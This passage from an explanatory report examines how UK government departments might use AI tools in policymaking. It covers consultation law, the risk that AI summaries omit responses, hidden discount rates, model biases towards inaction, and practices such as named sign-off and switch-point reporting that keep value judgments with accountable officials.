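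For a large consultation, that is a bad gamble. In the disability benefits evaluation, reviewers found that about 3,200 responses made a substantive point that fitted none of Consult's themes. Suppose only one in 1,000 such responses raises a legally significant point, independently of the others. The chance of missing at least one is:

1 − 0.999^3200 = 96%

The error rate is invented, and real responses often repeat each other, which would lower the result. But even a small error rate can expose an agency to a legal challenge when one unanswered comment is enough to support it. Ascher isn't sure that agencies can check a comment summary without repeating the whole review.

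English courts examine the process more closely. Under the Gunning principles, named after a 1985 case, a public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons and allow enough time. The fourth principle is that responses must be "conscientiously taken into account" (Local Government Lawyer, *Claimant fails in judicial review over SEND review consultation*). A minister doesn't have to read every response, but in a 2005 case about a ban on the herb kava, the Court of Appeal held that ministers can't be treated as knowing what their officials left out of a briefing. So if the summary omits the Traveller site and nobody else tells the minister about it, the minister hasn't considered it.

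In a 2025 case that did not involve AI, the High Court ruled that the London borough of Lambeth had acted unlawfully when it set up a low-traffic neighbourhood in Dulwich. Sharpe Pritchard's *Lessons in public consultation* explains that the council lost because it had not conscientiously considered the responses. It had overlooked a 53-page presentation from a residents' group. Local Government Lawyer reports that the court did not find the consultation process itself unlawful, because that would have required something to go "clearly and radically wrong". A department could run a well-designed consultation and still lose in court because an AI summary left out a long, detailed response.

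An accurate but unchecked summary would be harder to challenge, since the minister would have seen the main points. But if the department had to defend the summary in court, it would have no good evidence of its accuracy. In Consult's record, the incubator mentions unresolved legal concerns about the need for "all responses to be appropriately read and considered". Consult's usual process, in which officials review the themes and can check individual responses, is much easier to defend than an unchecked summary.

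The Gunning principles don't cover every request for opinions. In a case described in HSF Kramer's *Consultation or general information gathering* (2024), they didn't apply to a question that only gathered information for future policy, even though the document was labelled a consultation. The Court of Appeal decided in 2025 that they also don't always apply when a public body voluntarily seeks an interested party's views on a fairly definite proposal, according to Inner Temple Library's *Seeking views on “sufficiently crystallised” proposals will not always engage Gunning requirements* (2025). The principles might therefore not apply to an early call for ideas about road charges. Even when a public body breaks the rules, the court will usually let the decision stand if the outcome would very likely have been much the same without the breach.

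British public bodies must also consider how their policies affect people of different races, sexes, ages and other protected characteristics, whether or not they hold a consultation. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a police force had breached this duty by not doing enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. Nobody had to prove that it was. The same reasoning could require a department to check whether its summaries leave out the concerns of Travellers or disabled people, but it wouldn't require a check of the discount rate, because future generations aren't a protected group.

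## Which working practices keep value judgments with accountable people?

Officials keep the most control when they choose the discount rate and the weights before they use an advisory tool, then check its calculations in a spreadsheet. Other practices catch other problems, such as invented evidence or a bias towards doing nothing, but researchers have tried few of them on real advice to ministers. A practice also has to improve on current policymaking, which is often hasty.

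### How policy gets made without AI

Laura Gilbert, who used to work in the data science team at 10 Downing Street, argues for bringing AI into policymaking in *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026). At Downing Street, Gilbert more than once watched four men from the same school create a policy overnight, over pizza and beer, to be announced in the morning. Gilbert says almost every failure happened because "nobody asked the questions" that would have shown the flaws.

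One of Gilbert's examples is a £3.7 billion reform of probation, the supervision of offenders outside prison. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice began handing low- and medium-risk cases to 21 private companies and paying them by results, without running a pilot. But reoffending data takes two years to arrive, and nobody can attribute it to a particular company. Ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. A language model could have prompted officials to consider how the ministry would measure each company's results, even late at night when no junior official would dare to raise the issue.

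But probation staff did oppose this reform, and in 2016 a parliamentary committee warned that the payment model couldn't work. The ministry carried on. In Tromsø, too, someone asked whether AI had generated the sources, and nobody was responsible for replying. A tool that lists twenty awkward questions will therefore help only if a named official has to answer the serious ones. The four men with the pizza could also get a chatbot to give them the best arguments for their plan.

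Experience doesn't guarantee good judgment either. *Predicting the Future?* (Pignataro, 2026) reports a talk in which Gilbert described policy experts dismissing her data models. She cited Philip Tetlock's study of expert predictions to argue that such decisions often rest on confidence more than accuracy. Her argument is a good reason to check experts' forecasts, but it offers little guidance on who should decide how long poorer households ought to wait for help.

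### Will officials still know enough to check the tool?

An official who doesn't examine an AI-generated draft closely may miss that it has "implicitly elevated some political principles over others", as Jordan Urban warns in the Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*. The minister may then receive advice that conflicts with the government's own values. Noticing the draft's slant takes knowledge of the subject, which officials have traditionally gained by gathering and summarizing evidence, tasks they now give to models.

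Urban suggests reserving some basic tasks for junior officials, having senior officials train them more like apprentices, or posting them to frontline services first. Reserving tasks is less efficient but easy to start, so Urban would begin there and pilot the others. In *Technology is changing and so should the civil service*, a shorter version of the argument in Computer Weekly, Urban adds that officials would learn more if they changed policy areas less often.

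Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, likewise recommend that institutions keep the capacity to work without a model. Neither they nor Urban measured whether policy officials are losing skills, so that loss is still a prediction. A department could start to test it by having a team occasionally write an options paper without the tool and compare it with the tool's version. This would also keep the team in practice and might reveal options that the tool tends to leave out.

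### What if every department uses the same model?

Institutions that use the same model also share its mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tests this concern in forecasting, where people can eventually check predictions against what happened. They can't use outcomes in the same way to detect a shared skew in value judgments.

Suppose five cities are each planning a road charge, and each has a 20% chance of getting an options paper that omits a discount for low-income drivers. If their tools make mistakes independently, the chance that all five papers omit it is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. If they share a model that makes the same mistake everywhere, the chance is 20%. In both cases, an average of one paper in five omits the discount. But with independent tools, at least one paper will almost certainly include it, and the other cities can copy it.

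Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the dangers of sharing an algorithm are exaggerated. Writing mainly about hiring, they point out that a shared algorithm doesn't leave more people jobless, because the number of jobs stays the same. That defence doesn't work for policy advice, because a shared model can leave poorer drivers out of every city's policy paper without adding any other group in their place.

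Their other arguments apply better. They accept that several different algorithms can gather more information than one of similar quality, though combining them into a single system might work at least as well. They also suggest that bias may be easier to find and remove when everyone uses one system. For example, if all departments use the same tool, someone needs to test its discount rate only once.

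### Choosing the values before the model runs

Before asking for an analysis, an official can write down the discount rate, the distributional weights, the criteria and whose gains and losses count, then give these to the tool as instructions. A British official would take the first two from the Green Book and ask the minister about anything it leaves open. Because the choices are recorded first, others can see if someone later changes them to favour a particular option.

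Models seem to follow numbers well, as Fish and colleagues found with interest rates, but they follow values stated in words less reliably. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested how medical advice from four families of models changed when patients said what mattered to them. The models nearly always acknowledged the patient's values, but some changed their advice much more than others. On a measure of whether the advice moved in the right direction, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.0 and Gemini 3 Pro only 0.625. Requiring the models to list the patient's values first made their advice less responsive to those values.

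A minister's request to "give proper weight to poorer households" needs interpretation, unlike an interest rate. The official should express it as a number where possible, then check that changing the number changes the result.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), which presents a framework for comparing AI policies, acknowledges that selecting the attributes and writing the scoring rules involve value judgments as much as setting the weights does. For example, an official who sets weights only for travel time and clean air has also decided to leave out noise.

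### Showing results across a range

A range shows how much a recommendation depends on the values behind it. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, built this into a method for choosing policies against harms from AI in the media. Members of the public had suggested the policies, such as making news publishers disclose their use of AI. The method scores each combination of policies:

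score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public support

The 31 possible policies against political manipulation could be combined in 2^31, or more than two billion, ways. An algorithm searched for good combinations instead of trying them all. When cost, popularity and harm reduction counted equally, it picked only a few cheap and popular policies. When harm reduction counted most, it picked a large and varied set. A user who ran it once would have seen only one of these results.

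Some value judgments are built into the calculation of harm reduction, which is itself a weighted sum in which severity counts for 0.65 and the number of people affected for 0.35. Varying α, β and γ doesn't change these weights, although Barnett and colleagues say analysts can change them. The harm scores are also a language model's estimates of how serious the public would think each harm was, so they don't measure whether the policies would work.

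Whoever picks the range can slant the result too. For options A and B in the first section, B wins at every rate from 2% to 3%, while a range of 3% to 7% makes the choice look evenly balanced. Reporting a switch point, the value at which the recommendation changes, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the range chosen. It also partly answers Freeman and Groom, who want a single official rate and no sensitivity tests. The paper can use the official rate for its main result and add one sentence on how far the rate would have to move to change the recommendation.

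### Written protocols and named sign-off

A protocol is a team's written instructions for using a model. In *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (2026), Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of Cambridge describe using one that specified the model's role, the steps and the output format, and required a quotation with every code (a label for a passage). They compared four ways of analysing 63 United Nations documents and thought a chatbot following this protocol best balanced depth with scope, although it needed manual checks throughout.

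In their more automated method, a script sent each document to a model separately and produced 57 overlapping themes. The researchers then wrote rules that merged these into nine. Whoever writes such rules decides which themes exist, so Turobov and Coyle treat the protocol as a governance document. They want each department's accountable officer to approve how it uses models, including whether documents may leave the building.

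The amount of checking can vary with the task. *Balancing innovation and accountability* (Bennett Institute for Public Policy, 2025) describes a guide by Turobov that sorts uses into four levels, from foundational tasks to critical decisions, with different safeguards for each. A department using such a scheme should consider what a document will influence as well as what kind of document it is. A one-page summary may carry more risk than its format suggests, because it may be the only page a minister reads.

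Fourie and colleagues want a named person to be accountable for every decision a model contributes to. They also want fuller disclosure as the model's role moves from wording to substance. They followed their own advice by disclosing that a model wrote the first draft of their summary table.

Naming people can also put the blame in the wrong place. Ben Green objected that human oversight rules make staff responsible for flaws they can't see. An advice paper could reduce this risk by naming the person who approved the discount rate and weights separately from the person who checked the draft. A minister who later questions the rate could then ask the person who chose it. Turobov and Coyle compared ways of analysing documents, but nobody appears to have tested whether named sign-off improves advice.

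### Asking several models, and reversing the question

Asking several models the same question can reveal choices that a single answer hides. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments on a US rule on which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. Each model averaged 93–96% accuracy in identifying whether a comment supported the rule. But when the models described the main argument in their own words, all four agreed on the theme for only 1.4% of the comments, and they gave three or four different themes for 78%.

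Full agreement rose to 30% when the models had to choose from a list written by nutrition experts. Najera and colleagues think the list suppressed the disagreement without resolving it. They recommend keeping each model's interpretation visible and using disagreements to decide which comments people should read. In a small trial, a human reader labelled 40 comments, saw the models' labels and then changed 21 of their own. Nine of the new labels were ones no model had suggested in the first round, so the reader was clearly doing more than picking the most popular answer. With only one reader, the trial can't show that the revisions were improvements.

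Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, and four models may provide much less than four independent opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially the more accurate models. In one dataset, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though they have no publicly known link.

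Reversing a question tests for a different problem, a preference for doing nothing. An official could ask "Should the city introduce a road charge?" and, in a new chat, "A road charge starts on Monday unless the council stops it. Should the council stop it?" A tool that answers no to both is favouring inaction, since its advice leads to no charge in the first case and a charge in the second.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tried this with 218 pairs of moral dilemmas. Across eight models, the share of pairs in which a model chose inaction both times ranged from 6% to 55%. The average was 30%, compared with 17% for a random sample of dilemmas, because the researchers had selected cases on which moral theories conflict. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model with the lowest rate, had the opposite problem more often, choosing to act both times in 23% of pairs.

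The preference for inaction grew, rather than shrank, when researchers asked models to argue against their first answer or to imagine the reversed case before answering. It did shrink when models stated a moral principle and then applied it, but they also chose action in both versions of the case more often. An official should therefore ask the reversed question separately instead of telling the tool to "consider the other side".

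### Separating options from recommendations, and attaching quotations

If an official asks for options and a recommendation together, the tool may list weak alternatives that make the one it recommends look good. The official can instead ask only for options, add others from colleagues and the people affected, and settle the list before requesting a comparison. The official could then write the recommendation personally. Lee and colleagues suspect that once a model has given an answer, its later reasoning may simply justify that answer. This indirectly supports asking for options separately, but nobody appears to have tested the practice on policy papers.

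The evidence on using AI to find options is also thin. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes a tool from the British charity Nesta that searches for policy evidence. Forty people at the health department have piloted it. The team collected usage data and interviewed users, which can show whether people found the tool useful but not which options they would have found without it. Urban warns that models tend to give standard answers unless the user pushes them.

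Officials can check a draft faster if every factual statement links to a quoted passage in a real document, and they can catch an invented source in minutes. Quotations can also improve a reader's judgment. In Najera and colleagues' trial, the reader first labelled one comment as being about the health of less wealthy people, then broadened the label after seeing a passage that a model had quoted. But accurate quotations can still support a one-sided argument, and they don't show which options a draft leaves out.

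### Can simulated people fill the gaps?

An official can also ask a model to play someone who isn't in the room. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried this with 19 students discussing how to make their university greener. A tool transcribed each group's conversation and invented three people whom the plans might affect, such as a local business owner or a member of the maintenance staff. It then listed what each might disagree with or find missing.

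The students agreed that the tool prompted discussion of missing perspectives. Some groups later recommended questions for an expert panel about costs to small businesses, a concern the invented owners had raised. The students found the tool's own questions less useful because many were too general. They also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but there was no control group and they had also spent the day in other discussions. One student worried that the tool could be "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices".

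Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, propose strict limits for simulations of whole populations:

- Officials should not treat simulations of marginalized groups as neutral technical findings.
- The people being simulated should help choose the scenarios and outcomes, and be able to contest the results.
- The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, chose its scenarios and validated it, and the commissioner should not control the validation.

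They give two main reasons. The first is misuse, since a government could use a simulation of how immigrants behave to design harsher deportations as well as better services. The second is that nobody can fully check a forecast about a policy that is never adopted.

A team with a week to write an options paper couldn't meet these conditions, but it may not need to if it uses the simulation only to find questions. Asking the simulation what a night-shift cleaner might say about the road charge, for example, could prompt an official to go and ask some cleaners. But if the team reports that simulated low-income drivers mostly accept the charge, it is making a claim about real people and needs the full safeguards. Barnett and colleagues' method falls between these uses because real people suggested and rated the policies, while a model estimated the effects of combining them.

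### The minister's briefing on options A and B

A British team that followed these practices might give the minister a page like this about option A (150 million in year 5, to households on the median income) and option B (300 million in year 25, to households on half the median):

| Part of the briefing | Content |
|---|---|
| Main result | At the official 3% rate, B is worth 143.3 million and A 129.4 million. |
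| With the Green Book's weight of 2.46 | B is worth about 353 million and A is unchanged. |
| Switch points | A becomes better above a rate of 3.5% without weights, or 8.3% with them. |
| The choice | Help middle-income households soon, or give poorer households more help 20 years later. |
| Another option | If the projects can be split, half of each is worth about 136 million at 3% without weights. |
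| Evidence | Each forecast comes with a quotation and a link to its source. |
| Use of AI | The tool suggested options and drafted the text. A spreadsheet produced the figures. |
| Responsibility | One named official approved the rate and weights, and another checked the draft. |

The row on splitting the money matters because the original question offered only two choices. A minister who cares about both groups might prefer to fund half of each option even though B scores higher.

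Suppose an official skips all this and asks which option is better value. The tool uses a 7% rate without disclosing it and recommends A. Reversing the question won't reveal the problem, because at 7% the tool favours A either way. Asking other models may not help either, because all 16 models that Fish and colleagues tested have implied rates that favour A without weights. If those rates carry over to public money, the official might take the models' agreement as strong confirmation, even though the Green Book's rate favours B.

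Asking the tool to explain itself is a reasonable start. In an exchange shown in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a chatbot said it had chosen between small sums now and later by estimating a discount rate commonly seen in experiments on people. A department would want to know if its tool had copied the impatience of people in such experiments. But a model's explanation may not match what actually produced its answer, so a calculation is safer. If the tool says that A is worth 106.9 million today, the official can work backwards:

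r = (150 / 106.9)^(1/5) − 1 = 7.0%

| Practice | Would it expose the 7% rate? | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol and sign-off | Only if the protocol requires the rate | Protocols for analysing documents, but not sign-off |
| Fixing the rate first | Yes, if someone recalculates the result | Whether models follow a stated rate in simple choices |
| Range or switch point | Yes | How weights change the policies selected, but not ministers' decisions |
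| Several models | Possibly not | Sorting public comments |
| Reversed question | No | Moral dilemmas |
| Separate options and recommendation | No | Not tested directly |
| Quotations | Only if the rate needs a source too | Use in document analysis, but not in ministers' briefings |
| Simulated people | Unlikely | One small trial without a control group |

A department could test the most promising practices itself. It could give two groups of officials the same draft with a hidden 7% rate, ask only one group to write down a rate and recalculate the result, and count how many people in each group notice the problem.
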